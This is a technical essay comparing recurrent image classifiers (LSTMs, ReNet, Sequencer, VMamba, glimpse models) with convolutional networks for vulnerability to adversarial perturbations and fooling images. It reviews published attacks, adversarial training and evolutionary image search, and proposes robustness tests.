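# Adversarial and fooling weaknesses of recurrent image classifiers, compared with convolutional networks

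## Adversarial examples, fooling images and the question about recurrent classifiers

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers train it by adjusting a large number of weights until its labels agree with human labels on a collection of example pictures. Research on classifier errors often uses three collections: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 grey pixels), CIFAR-10 (colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and ImageNet (about 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes).

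The best classifiers now match or beat people on the ImageNet test, but they fail in two ways that people do not. Someone who knows the classifier can change a photograph too slightly for viewers to notice and still get a wrong label. People can also create images that show no recognizable object but that the classifier labels with near certainty. Researchers found both failures in convolutional networks, but have paid much less attention to whether recurrent networks, which process an image in steps and carry a hidden state from one step to the next, fail in the same ways.

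### Scores, softmax and confidence

A convolutional network applies small filters at every position of an image. Each filter is a grid of weights, often three pixels by three. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the grid by the weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image contains the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The next layer applies its own filters to the resulting maps of sums and so detects combinations of edges. After several layers, the network reduces the maps to one score per class. A recurrent classifier typically computes the same kind of scores from its hidden state.

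That last stage is usually a softmax, which turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive shares that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}$$

The classifier's confidence in its label is the largest probability the softmax assigns. With ten classes, a score that exceeds each of the others by 11.4 gives a confidence of 99.99 percent. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so confidence measures only how far the top score exceeds the others, not how much the picture resembles a member of the class. Unless "none of these" is one of the classes, the softmax has to divide all the probability among the real classes, even when the input is random noise.

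Confidence levels also differ between classifiers. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report typical confidence of 95 percent or more for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, and 60 to 70 percent for networks trained to resist attack on test images they classify correctly. A confidence score of 90 percent is therefore not comparable across models.

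### Two failures with different starting points

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a picture that a network classified correctly and searched for a very small change that would make the network assign it to a wrong class of their choosing. They got AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, to label pictures of other things "ostrich", although the altered pictures looked the same as the originals. The search also worked on networks without convolution, including a linear softmax classifier. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different architecture or different training images.

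In the notation that is now standard, $x$ is a picture with the correct label $c^*$, and an adversarial example is $x + \delta$ such that

$$\arg\max_c \, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The first condition is that the network gives a wrong label. The second is that no single pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness in each colour channel. Most of the comparisons between networks measure the change this way, though other measures exist.

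Such changes can still fool a classifier after the image is printed. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes an experiment that used phone photos of printed images to test a convolutional ImageNet classifier. In one setting, the classifier correctly labeled 79.8 percent of the clean prints and 36.4 percent of the altered ones.

A fooling image can start from noise, a blank field or a random pattern. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced static and abstract patterns that a small convolutional network labelled as particular digits with 99.99 percent confidence. AlexNet labelled similar images as starfish or remote controls with at least 99.6 percent confidence. People could not recognise the objects, though once they knew the label they could sometimes see what had triggered it, such as the red stitching in a "baseball".

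A tester can score an adversarial example automatically by comparing the classifier's answer with the label of the original picture. A fooling image has no correct label, so the tester needs a confidence threshold and some evidence that people don't recognize anything in the image.

Resistance to adversarial examples does not guarantee resistance to fooling images, or vice versa. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) points out that training against small perturbations directly constrains a classifier only close to natural images. The paper also raises a fair objection to fooling images as evidence. Classifiers are trained to tell objects from one another, not to tell objects from non-objects. A confident label on static is an error, but it reveals less about where the classifier draws the line between, say, cats and dogs.

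Salvatore and colleagues nonetheless argue that adversarial examples and fooling images have the same cause. They consider the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90 percent confidence. For an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10, their samples from this set spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. By the same measure, real pictures of a class spread over about 10. A set that fills so much of the space contains a huge number of fooling images. It also passes close to every real picture, so a small change to the picture is enough to reach it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust to attack.

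The geometric explanation is appealing, but the correlation supports it less than it seems to. Salvatore and colleagues generated each sample by starting from new random noise and changing it until the network's confidence passed the threshold. If a network is easy to fool, the noise needs little change, so the samples remain almost as spread out as the noise they came from. The measured dimension is therefore partly another measure of how easy the network is to fool. The study did not include a recurrent network.

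### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered the explanation that matters most for recurrent models. Suppose a score is simply a weighted sum of the pixels, $w^\top x$. An attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$ with no element larger than $\varepsilon$. The score then changes by $w^\top \eta$, and the change is greatest when every element of $\eta$ takes the sign of its weight:

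$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w^\top\eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the average absolute weight. The cap on each pixel stays fixed while the sum grows with $n$, unless the weights shrink in proportion.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If, for illustration, the weights average 0.05 in magnitude and the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the attacker can shift the score by about 4.8. In a two-class problem, that shift takes a classifier from 92 percent confidence in the right class to 92 percent in the wrong one. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the weights are roughly equal in magnitude, it typically shifts the score by about 0.09, which is about 55 times less.

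Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that a deep network behaves enough like a weighted sum for the same attack to work. They took the gradient of the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class) with respect to the pixels, and moved every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raised the loss. On MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, this single step raised the error of a linear softmax classifier to 99.9 percent. A maxout network, a deeper type built from linear pieces, reached 89.4 percent error, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. A change this large would be obvious in a photograph, but people can still read the MNIST digits easily because nearly all the pixels are either ink or blank.

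The derivation requires many inputs and a nearly linear response, but not convolution. Goodfellow and colleagues name LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, among the models that designers make "very linear" so that they train easily. This implies that recurrent classifiers should also be vulnerable to adversarial examples, but they did not test one. The derivation also uses a single weighted sum, whereas in a recurrent network a change to an early part of the image passes through many updates of the hidden state before it reaches the scores, and may grow or fade on the way.

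There is evidence against the strict version of the linear account. A network made of linear pieces divides the space of pictures into regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from a picture to its adversarial version crosses many of these regions, more than a path in a random direction does, so the two pictures do not sit in one linear region. I think a looser form of the accumulation argument could still hold, because slopes can change from region to region and still point mostly the same way.

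Radial basis function (RBF) networks, which respond strongly only near stored reference points, give some support to that looser form. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, such a network still mislabelled 55.4 percent of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2 percent. When given pure random noise, it never assigned any digit a probability above one half, whereas the maxout network did so 98.35 percent of the time. Other explanations have not been ruled out, including that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot see.

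### Attacks, robust accuracy and adversarial training

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In practice, a white-box attack on an image classifier uses the target's own gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model and then tries it on the target.

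Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Strictly, an image should count only if no perturbation within the budget makes the classifier mislabel it. Testers can't check every perturbation, so they run strong attacks and count the images on which every attack fails. The published figure is therefore an upper bound that stronger attacks may lower.

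The main defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as a single problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change to a picture $x$ with label $y$ that raises the loss $L$ the most. The outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights $\theta$ on those worst cases. The formula does not depend on the architecture, so an engineer can train a recurrent network this way too.

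Their CIFAR-10 results, now mainly of historical interest, show how much measured accuracy can depend on the choice of attack. The adversarially trained network had 87.3 percent accuracy on clean pictures and 45.8 percent under a 20-step white-box attack with a budget of 8/255. Under a 7-step attack computed on an independently trained copy, its accuracy was 64.2 percent, or 86.0 percent when the copy had been trained only on clean pictures. Testing with only the last of these attacks would have shown almost no weakness.

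Adversarial training has improved since then without closing the gap. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined, an ordinary one with 94.78 percent clean accuracy had zero robust accuracy at 8/255, and one of the most robust reached 71 percent. On ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 4/255, Reznik and colleagues list 42.2 percent for ResNet-101 and 60.1 percent for ConvNeXt-L. Both are adversarially trained convolutional networks, but ConvNeXt-L has over four times as many weights and a longer training schedule. Since two convolutional networks can differ by 18 points, comparing a recurrent network with a convolutional one may reveal little about recurrence unless their size and training match.

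### Three tests for a recurrent classifier

Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, noted that work on attacks and defences had until recently concentrated on images and convolutional networks, but that later work had shown recurrent classifiers to be vulnerable too. Their own experiments were on malware detection, where the input is a sequence of discrete symbols and a pixel budget does not apply. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) is more relevant because its targets include a plain recurrent network that classifies MNIST digits. However, small grey digits differ greatly from photographs, and a successful attack on them does not show how recurrent and convolutional networks compare, which takes three separate tests.

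To test whether a recurrent classifier can be fooled, the tester starts from noise or a blank field, searches for an image that the classifier assigns to each class, and then asks people what they see. The classifier shares the weakness of convolutional networks if the search reaches most classes with images that people cannot recognise, at confidence levels like those it gives to real pictures. The threshold should be based on each model's confidence on real pictures, since a fixed 99 percent would make a model that rarely reaches that level look more resistant than it is. A failed search is weak evidence of resistance by itself, because the result can depend on the search method. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images for AlexNet pixel by pixel, the median confidence over the thousand classes was 21.59 percent, but it was 88.11 percent on the same network when they used a method that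 favoured regular patterns.

Testers can measure a recurrent classifier's weakness to small perturbations by comparing its accuracy under a white-box attack, at a stated budget, with that of a convolutional network with similar training and clean accuracy. The recurrent network shares the weakness if its accuracy collapses at budgets where random noise of the same size does little harm. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ordinarily trained convolutional networks falls to about zero at 8/255. If the recurrent network stays much more accurate, the tester still has to show that the attack was working, because gradients that pass through many steps can become useless to an attacker even when inputs that fool the network still exist.

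Cue-conflict images can test whether a recurrent classifier decides by local texture. Each image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and the tester counts how often the classifier's answer matches each cue. If a recurrent network chooses the texture's class about as often as a comparable convolutional network does on the same images, it relies on texture to a similar degree. Nguyen and colleagues found an early hint of this reliance in AlexNet, whose confidence often dropped a little when they removed some copies of a repeated element from a fooling image. A network that had learned the overall structure of objects should not have gained confidence from the extra copies.

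A classifier could pass one of these tests and fail another, and failing all three would not show that texture reliance causes the other errors. MNIST digits have hardly any texture, yet the linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked got 99.9 percent of the altered digits wrong. A classifier can therefore be vulnerable to adversarial examples without relying on texture, though texture reliance may still add to the weakness in photographs.

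## Choosing how the recurrent network reads the image

Before testing a recurrent network, the tester has to turn the two-dimensional image into a sequence. A convolutional network doesn't require this step because its filters cover the whole image at once. For the recurrent network, the tester chooses what goes in at each step, in what order, and which rule updates the hidden state. These choices determine how many updates lie between a pixel and the class scores, and therefore how much an attacker's change to that pixel can grow or fade.

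### Three update rules

A plain recurrent network combines the new input $x_t$ with the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$:

$$h_t = \phi(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

The weight matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$ stay the same at every step. The function $\phi$ is usually tanh, which squashes values into the range from −1 to 1, or a rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero. After the last step, $T$, another weight matrix turns $h_T$ into class scores. The chain rule gives the influence of one input on the final state:

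$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_t} = D_T U \, D_{T-1} U \cdots D_{t+1} U \, D_t W$$

Here $D_k$ is the diagonal matrix of the slopes of $\phi$ at step $k$. Every later step multiplies the influence by $U$ again. An early pixel's influence decays exponentially if these factors shrink vectors and grows exponentially if they stretch them.

An LSTM keeps a separate memory, the cell $c_t$, and controls it with three gates:

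$$\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps each value into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content enters the cell, the forget gate $f_t$ how much old content stays, and the output gate $o_t$ how much passes to the next layer. What the cell stores at step $t$ reaches $c_T$ directly, multiplied only by the later forget gates, so gates close to one preserve it. An early pixel can also influence the later gates through $h_{t-1}$ and so change what the network keeps of later pixels. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is simpler and has no separate cell. Its gate $u_t$ mixes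 the old state with a new candidate: $h_t = (1-u_t)\odot h_{t-1} + u_t \odot \tilde h_t$.

A state-space model has no squashing function between one state and the next:

$$h_t = \bar A h_{t-1} + \bar B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, compute $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ from learned matrices $A$ and $B$ and a step size $\Delta$:

$$\bar A = e^{\Delta A}, \qquad \bar B = (\Delta A)^{-1}(e^{\Delta A} - I)\,\Delta B$$

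The step size $\Delta$ works like a gate, setting how much of the old state the model keeps and how much of the input it adds. For a state with a single value, $A=-1$ and $B=1$, the model keeps 99 percent of the old state and adds 1 percent of the input when $\Delta = 0.01$, but keeps 5 percent and adds 95 percent when $\Delta = 3$. Earlier state-space models used the same $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ at every step, whereas Mamba computes all three from the current input, so it can keep some inputs and skip others.

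### Why a model computed in parallel still counts as recurrent

If $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ are fixed, the recurrence unrolls into a weighted sum of the inputs:

$$y_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C \bar A^{\,T-t} \bar B \, x_t$$

A state-space model with fixed weights is equivalent to a convolution with a one-dimensional filter as long as the sequence, so it is both a recurrent and a convolutional network. This equivalence does not hold for Mamba, because its weights change with the input and so do not form a fixed filter.

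Mamba still doesn't have to run one step after another. Each step turns the state $h$ into $a h + b$, and two such steps in a row make another of the same form:

$$a_2(a_1 h + b_1) + b_2 = (a_2 a_1)h + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

The hardware can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. A sequence of 784 steps takes about ten rounds of merging to reach the final state. The result matches the step-by-step calculation except for rounding. A plain RNN or LSTM can't be computed this way because its squashing functions act on the previous state.

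Gu and Dao call their model, Mamba, "fully recurrent", which makes sense if the term means that each state depends on the one before, whatever order a chip does the arithmetic in. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) likewise describes Mamba and its successor Mamba-2 as closely related to RNNs. The order of the arithmetic doesn't change the function an attacker differentiates. A stricter definition could require a nonlinear state update, which would exclude most of the recent image models, so a tester who reports a result for "recurrent networks" should name the update rule.

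### One pixel or one row at a time

The most literal way to read an image is to feed in one pixel per step, row by row, from the top left corner to the bottom right. An MNIST digit then takes 784 steps. The network updates its state 783 more times after reading the first pixel, but classifies the image immediately after reading the last. Vertically adjacent pixels are 28 steps apart.

Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015), in *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*, trained networks with 100 hidden units this way. Plain networks with ordinary starting weights failed. A rectifier network whose matrix $U$ started as the identity, so that each state began as a copy of the last, reached 3 percent test error. Their LSTM had 34 percent, though they tuned it little and thought more tuning might improve it. When they shuffled the pixels into one random order, the same for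 all images, the identity-started network still beat the LSTM that read the pixels in their normal order, so it could classify digits even when neighbouring pixels did not arrive together.

Feeding in a whole row of 28 pixels per step shortens the sequence to 28 steps, so the top row passes through 27 further updates. If, for example, each update preserved 99 percent of an earlier input's influence, the first pixel would keep 0.04 percent of its influence in the pixel-by-pixel reading and 76 percent in the row-by-row one. However, $W$ has separate weights for each column, so the network applies different weights to a stroke that moves two pixels to the right. A convolutional network would apply the same filter in both places.

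For a small test, an ordinary RNN or LSTM can read the image pixel by pixel or row by row. A CIFAR-10 image takes 1,024 steps by pixel or 32 by row. At the usual ImageNet size of 224 by 224, reading by pixel takes 50,176 steps, so recurrent classifiers for photographs read patches.

### Sweeps across rows and columns

Visin, Kastner and colleagues (2015), in *ReNet*, replaced each convolutional layer with four recurrent networks. They cut the image into patches of 2 by 2 pixels, and two of the networks sweep each column of patches, one downwards and one upwards. For the patch $p_{i,j}$ in column $i$ and row $j$, the two states are

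$$v^{F}_{i,j} = f_F(v^{F}_{i,j-1},\, p_{i,j}), \qquad v^{R}_{i,j} = f_R(v^{R}_{i,j+1},\, p_{i,j})$$

where $f_F$ and $f_R$ can be plain, GRU or LSTM updates. Joined together, the two states describe a patch in the context of its column. The other two networks then sweep these descriptions along each row, left to right and right to left. Since every description already covers its column, each output of the layer depends on the whole image.

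On an MNIST digit, ReNet's first layer takes 14 steps in each direction, vertically and horizontally. Information from a pixel in one corner reaches the output at the opposite corner after 13 moves along each axis, compared with 783 moves when a network reads pixel by pixel. ReNet had test errors of 0.45 percent on MNIST and 12.35 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.28 and 4.5 percent for the best convolutional networks that Visin and colleagues listed. The MNIST gap is small enough for a fair comparison under attack, but on CIFAR-10 a tester would need either a better ReNet or a deliberately weaker convolutional network.

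*Sequencer* (Tatsunami and Taki, 2022) applied a similar design to ImageNet. It cuts a 224-by-224 picture into patches of 7 by 7 pixels, giving a 32-by-32 grid. In each block, one two-way LSTM reads the columns and another reads the rows. The two run in parallel, whereas ReNet's horizontal sweep starts only after the vertical one finishes. A fully connected layer then mixes the two results at each position. After the first four blocks, the network merges patches into a 16-by-16 grid. The smallest version has 18 blocks and takes about 350 LSTM steps in sequence.

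Within one block, a patch can influence only positions in its own row and column. After two blocks, its influence can spread to any position, along a row in one block and a column in the other. Tatsunami and Taki measured how much of this reach the trained network uses. They took the output at the centre of each block's map, computed its derivative with respect to every input pixel, kept the positive values and added them up over many images. The logarithm of these sums gives a map called the effective receptive field.

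Sequencer's receptive field was a cross at every depth, with little response beyond the area around the central row and column. The receptive field of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, was compact and widened from layer to layer. In the early layers, Sequencer's field was wider than ResNet-50's but narrower than that of DeiT, a vision transformer in which every patch can draw directly on every other patch. The cross likely appears because influence from a diagonal position has to persist through two sweeps, while influence along a row or column needs only one.

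Sequencer's classifier averages the outputs from all positions before it computes the class scores. The crosses at those positions together cover the whole image, so the corners can still affect the result even though they lie outside the central position's cross. The derivatives show only how the output responds to very small changes, not whether the network uses the arrangement of an object's parts. Tatsunami and Taki found that nearby patches tended to interact more strongly than distant ones, so a network that can connect distant patches may still depend mostly on nearby ones.

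Ablations, which change one part of the network and retrain it, show which design choices affect Sequencer's ImageNet accuracy. The small Sequencer scored 82.3 percent, and replacing its two-way LSTMs with one-way ones lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Without the mixing layer, it scored 81.6 percent with both the vertical and horizontal LSTMs, but about 75 percent with either one alone. A version that read all the patches as a single long sequence reached 78.0 percent.

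The gating rule mattered less. GRUs matched the LSTM version at 82.3 percent, and plain tanh networks scored 80.6. Tatsunami and Taki attribute the plain network's lower score to weaker modeling of long-range dependence, but it also had only 19 million weights against the LSTM version's 28 million, so some of the 1.7-point gap may come from size. Because the three versions share the same overall architecture and all classify photographs well, attacking each of them would show whether gates affect how well the attacks work.

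### Four-way scans

State-space models for images usually flatten the grid of patches into long sequences. *VMamba* (2024) describes a classifier that scans the grid along four routes: row by row from the top left, column by column from the top left, and both of these in reverse. A separate Mamba-type recurrence processes each route, and the network then puts the four results back on the grid and adds them.

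The first stage has a 56 by 56 grid, so each route has 3,136 steps. The later stages have 784, 196 and 49. Vertically adjacent positions are 56 steps apart on the row routes but one step apart on the column routes, so information can pass between them by the shorter route. Diagonal neighbours are at least 55 steps apart on every route. Because the scans run in both directions, each position can receive information from the entire image within a single layer, but that information has to pass through the state, and most of the models in the paper keep only one state value per channel.

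A derivative map like the one in the Sequencer study showed that the trained VMamba's central output responded to the whole image, and more evenly than that of Vim (Vision Mamba), which scans in two directions. VMamba's receptive field was mostly local at first and grew during training.

How far influence travels also depends on the learned decay. In *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) point out that if Mamba-2 multiplies its state by a factor $\lambda$ at each step, an input from $k$ steps back has a weight of $\lambda^k$, which favours nearby inputs. The original Mamba, the kind of recurrence VMamba uses, has no such simple formula because its step size varies with the input. This also lets a pixel affect how much information from earlier on the route is kept, because it changes the step size at its own position.

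### A few chosen glimpses

The recurrent attention model leaves out most of the image. Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, gave their network a small window, called a glimpse, which it moves from step to step. On MNIST the window was 8 by 8 pixels. A glimpse network turns the window's contents and position into a vector $g_t$, and the plain RNN rule with a rectifier updates the state:

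$$h_t = \max(0,\; W g_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

The position of the first glimpse is always random. The model draws each later position from a Gaussian distribution whose centre is set by its state. After the last glimpse, the model classifies the image.

The error was 42.85 percent with a single random glimpse. Two glimpses lowered it to 6.27 percent, four to 1.73 percent and six to 1.29 percent, about the same as a fully connected network that saw the whole digit. A seventh glimpse raised it slightly. Six windows cover at most 384 of the 784 pixels, so at least half the image could not affect a given answer. For larger images, the model adds wider windows at lower resolution, so pixels outside the sharp centre can still affect the answer, but only in blurred form.

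A pixel inside the window affects the answer by changing the hidden state and by changing where the model looks next. Ordinary gradients do not pass through the random choice of position, so Mnih and colleagues trained that part with REINFORCE, a method that makes choices more likely if they preceded a correct answer. For the same reason, an attacker who uses ordinary gradients cannot measure how a pixel changes where the model looks. Because the choice is random, one picture can also get different labels on different runs, so a tester has to attack and score it repeatedly. Gradients do pass through soft attention, which weights all positions instead of picking one.

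The table compares the ways of reading the image. Its third column gives the largest number of state updates between a pixel and an output it influences in the first recurrent layer.

| Reading | Steps in the sequence | Longest path | Patches or convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel by pixel, 28×28 | 784 | 783 | none |
| Row by row, 28×28 | 28 | 27 | none |
| ReNet, 28×28 | 14 down, then 14 across | 26 | 2×2 patches |
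| Sequencer, 224×224 | 32 down and 32 across, side by side | 31, own row or column only | 7×7 patches |
| VMamba, 224×224 | 3,136 on each of four routes | 3,135 | 3×3 convolutions throughout |
| Glimpses, 28×28 | 6 | 5 | none, but an 8×8 window |

### Current models and the convolution inside them

Research on recurrent image classifiers continued after VMamba, mostly with linear state updates. Alkin, Beck and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-LSTM*, cut the image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Successive blocks read them in opposite directions, from the top left and then from the bottom right. Despite its name, the model's update resembles Mamba's more than the LSTM equations above:

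$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, v_t k_t^\top$$

The memory $C_t$ is a matrix. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ and the vectors $v_t$ and $k_t$ depend only on the current input, which makes the update linear in the memory, so the network can run in parallel.

Alkin and colleagues also list ImageNet scores for several models with 22 to 28 million weights. Vision-LSTM scored 81.5 percent, Vim 80.5, and Vision-RWKV, which adapts a recurrent language model called RWKV, 80.1. A version of the convolutional network ConvNeXt that does not shrink the grid as usual scored 79.7. The training schedules differed, so these small gaps are weak evidence of which recurrence is best.

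Newer work often combines the two families. *VCMamba* (2025) joins convolutions with a multi-directional Mamba. VMamba is also still in use. Shabtay and colleagues used it to process the images in a model that matches images with text, and *Norm or Direction?* (2026) examines its internal features. It is a practical target because its smallest version is close to ConvNeXt-T in size (30 million weights against 29 million) and accuracy (82.6 percent against 82.1). Sequencer matches ConvNeXt-T about as well, but in training on the same hardware it processed 110 images per second against ConvNeXt-T's 337. That difference adds up in an attack that needs a forward and a backward pass for every step.

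Few of these networks are purely recurrent. Cutting an image into patches and multiplying each patch by the same weights is a convolution whose filter moves one full patch at a time. Sequencer summarises 49 pixels per patch this way before the first recurrent step, and Vision-LSTM summarises 256, so any fine texture inside a patch enters through that convolution. Vision-LSTM also has a 3-by-3 convolution in each block, and removing these lowered accuracy from 73.7 to 72.3 percent in a shorter training run. VMamba starts with two 3-by-3 convolutions, uses more to shrink the grid between stages, and has another inside every block.

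In VMamba's ablations, four-way scanning beat one-way scanning by 1.37 points of accuracy without the convolution inside each block (82.25 percent to 80.88), but by only 0.34 points with it (82.60 percent to 82.26). The convolution evidently supplied some of the two-dimensional information that a one-way scan lacks. If VMamba proves vulnerable to an attack or reliant on texture, the cause could therefore be the recurrence, the convolutions or both.

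A tester can narrow this down by attacking models that differ in one part. One pair is VMamba with and without the convolution in its blocks, although both versions keep the convolutions at the start and between stages. Another is VMamba and MambaOut, which keeps the convolutional part of a Mamba block and drops the state-space recurrence. An RNN or LSTM that reads small images row by row is the obvious choice for a test with no convolution at all.

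## Generating fooling images

An LSTM that reads a digit row by row contains no convolution, so convolutional filters could not be the cause of any fooling images found for it. A suitable test would repeat the search that Nguyen and colleagues ran on two convolutional networks, AlexNet and a version of LeNet (a small digit classifier with 0.94 percent error on MNIST). They had hoped the search would produce recognisable pictures.

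### One champion per class

Their main search is an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites. It keeps an archive with one place per class, and each place holds the image that has so far received the highest confidence for that class. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an image from the archive at random.
2. Make a copy with random changes.
3. Run the classifier on the copy and read its confidence in every class.
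4. Wherever the copy beats the current champion, put the copy in that place.

One copy can become the best image for several classes, and the best image for one class can become the parent of the best image for another, so a single run covers all thousand ImageNet classes. The search uses only the classifier's output probabilities.

Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of encoding an image. The direct encoding is a list of pixel values, 784 for a digit and 196,608 for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. Each value starts out random. At first, each has a 10 percent chance of changing when the image is copied, and that chance halves every 1,000 generations.

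The indirect encoding is a small pattern-producing network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its brightness or colour. Its nodes apply simple functions such as a sine or a Gaussian. A Gaussian of the horizontal coordinate makes the image symmetrical, and a sine of the vertical coordinate makes it repeat from top to bottom. Evolution changes the weights and adds nodes, so one mutation can alter the whole image in a regular way. The encoding can produce recognisable objects if selection favours them. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used such networks to breed pictures of recognisable things by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label often matched the breeder's name for the picture.

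Gradient ascent is a third search. It computes how the probability of a chosen class changes with each pixel and moves the pixels in the direction that raises it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x \, p_c(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet picture plus very faint noise and kept updating the image until AlexNet's confidence reached 99.99 percent. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable. When they also shrank the image slightly towards the average picture at every step, more recognisable parts appeared and the mean confidence was 98.6 percent.

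### Results on digits and photographs

On MNIST, every run with the direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to find images of static that LeNet labelled as digits with at least 99.99 percent confidence, with one for each of the ten digits. Pattern-producing networks needed only a few generations. Their images were no more recognisable, but they shared some features with the digits. Images labelled 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those labelled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

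AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the direct encoding had a median confidence of 22 percent and had reached 99 percent for only 45 of the thousand classes. The pattern-producing networks reached a median of 88 percent in 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real test photographs was 60.3 percent, or 86.7 percent on those it classified correctly. The gap between the encodings probably comes from the search. An early mutation of a directly encoded image changes nearly 20,000 values independently, and most of the effects of these changes on the score cancel out.

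High-confidence fooling images were hardest to produce for dog and cat classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that AlexNet overfitted these classes less because it had seen more dogs and cats, or that an image that scores highly for one breed also scores highly for similar breeds, which lowers the softmax probability of any single breed. If the second explanation is right, the number and similarity of the classes affect the result, so a fair comparison between a recurrent and a convolutional network must use the same classes for both.

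Many of the regular images repeated one motif. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, AlexNet's confidence dropped slightly, which shows that extra copies count as extra evidence. They inferred that such networks tend to learn low- and middle-level features rather than the global structure of objects. The drop supports this inference less strongly, because a network that used both the parts and their arrangement could also gain confidence from more parts. Cue-conflict images test the inference more directly.

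The images also transferred partly between networks. With two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights, 64.4 percent of the images evolved on one got the same label from the other, and 6.1 percent got the same label with at least 99 percent confidence from both. For two copies of LeNet, the figures were 46.0 and 27.3 percent. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a convolutional network with a different design, about a fifth of the labels matched. Evolving images to raise the average confidence of three different networks still produced fooling images for 231 classes at 90 percent confidence or more.

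A first test of a recurrent classifier could use fooling images evolved on a convolutional one. If the two classifiers usually gave these images the same labels, that would be good evidence of a shared weakness. Low agreement would be only weak evidence against one, because even separately trained copies of the same network often disagree on such images.

### Running the search on an LSTM

Apparently no one has published a search for fooling images on a recurrent image classifier. The plain recurrent network in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* would have been a suitable target. It has 56 hidden units, reads digits row by row and classifies 96 percent of them correctly, but the paper covers only small changes to real digits. A similar failure occurs outside vision. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes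 text models that kept their predictions, with similar confidence, on inputs cut down until they looked almost random to people.

A tester trains an LSTM with, for example, 128 units on the 28 rows of each digit, sets up an archive with ten places, and feeds every candidate image to the network row by row. The confidence scores come from the hidden state after the last row. The tester then repeats the search on a LeNet-type network, with the same number of candidates and several independent runs.

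Evolutionary search doesn't use gradients, so unlike gradient ascent, it still works if they vanish on the way back through the LSTM's 28 time steps. If evolutionary search finds fooling images and gradient ascent does not, then the gradient search failed and the LSTM is not resistant to fooling.

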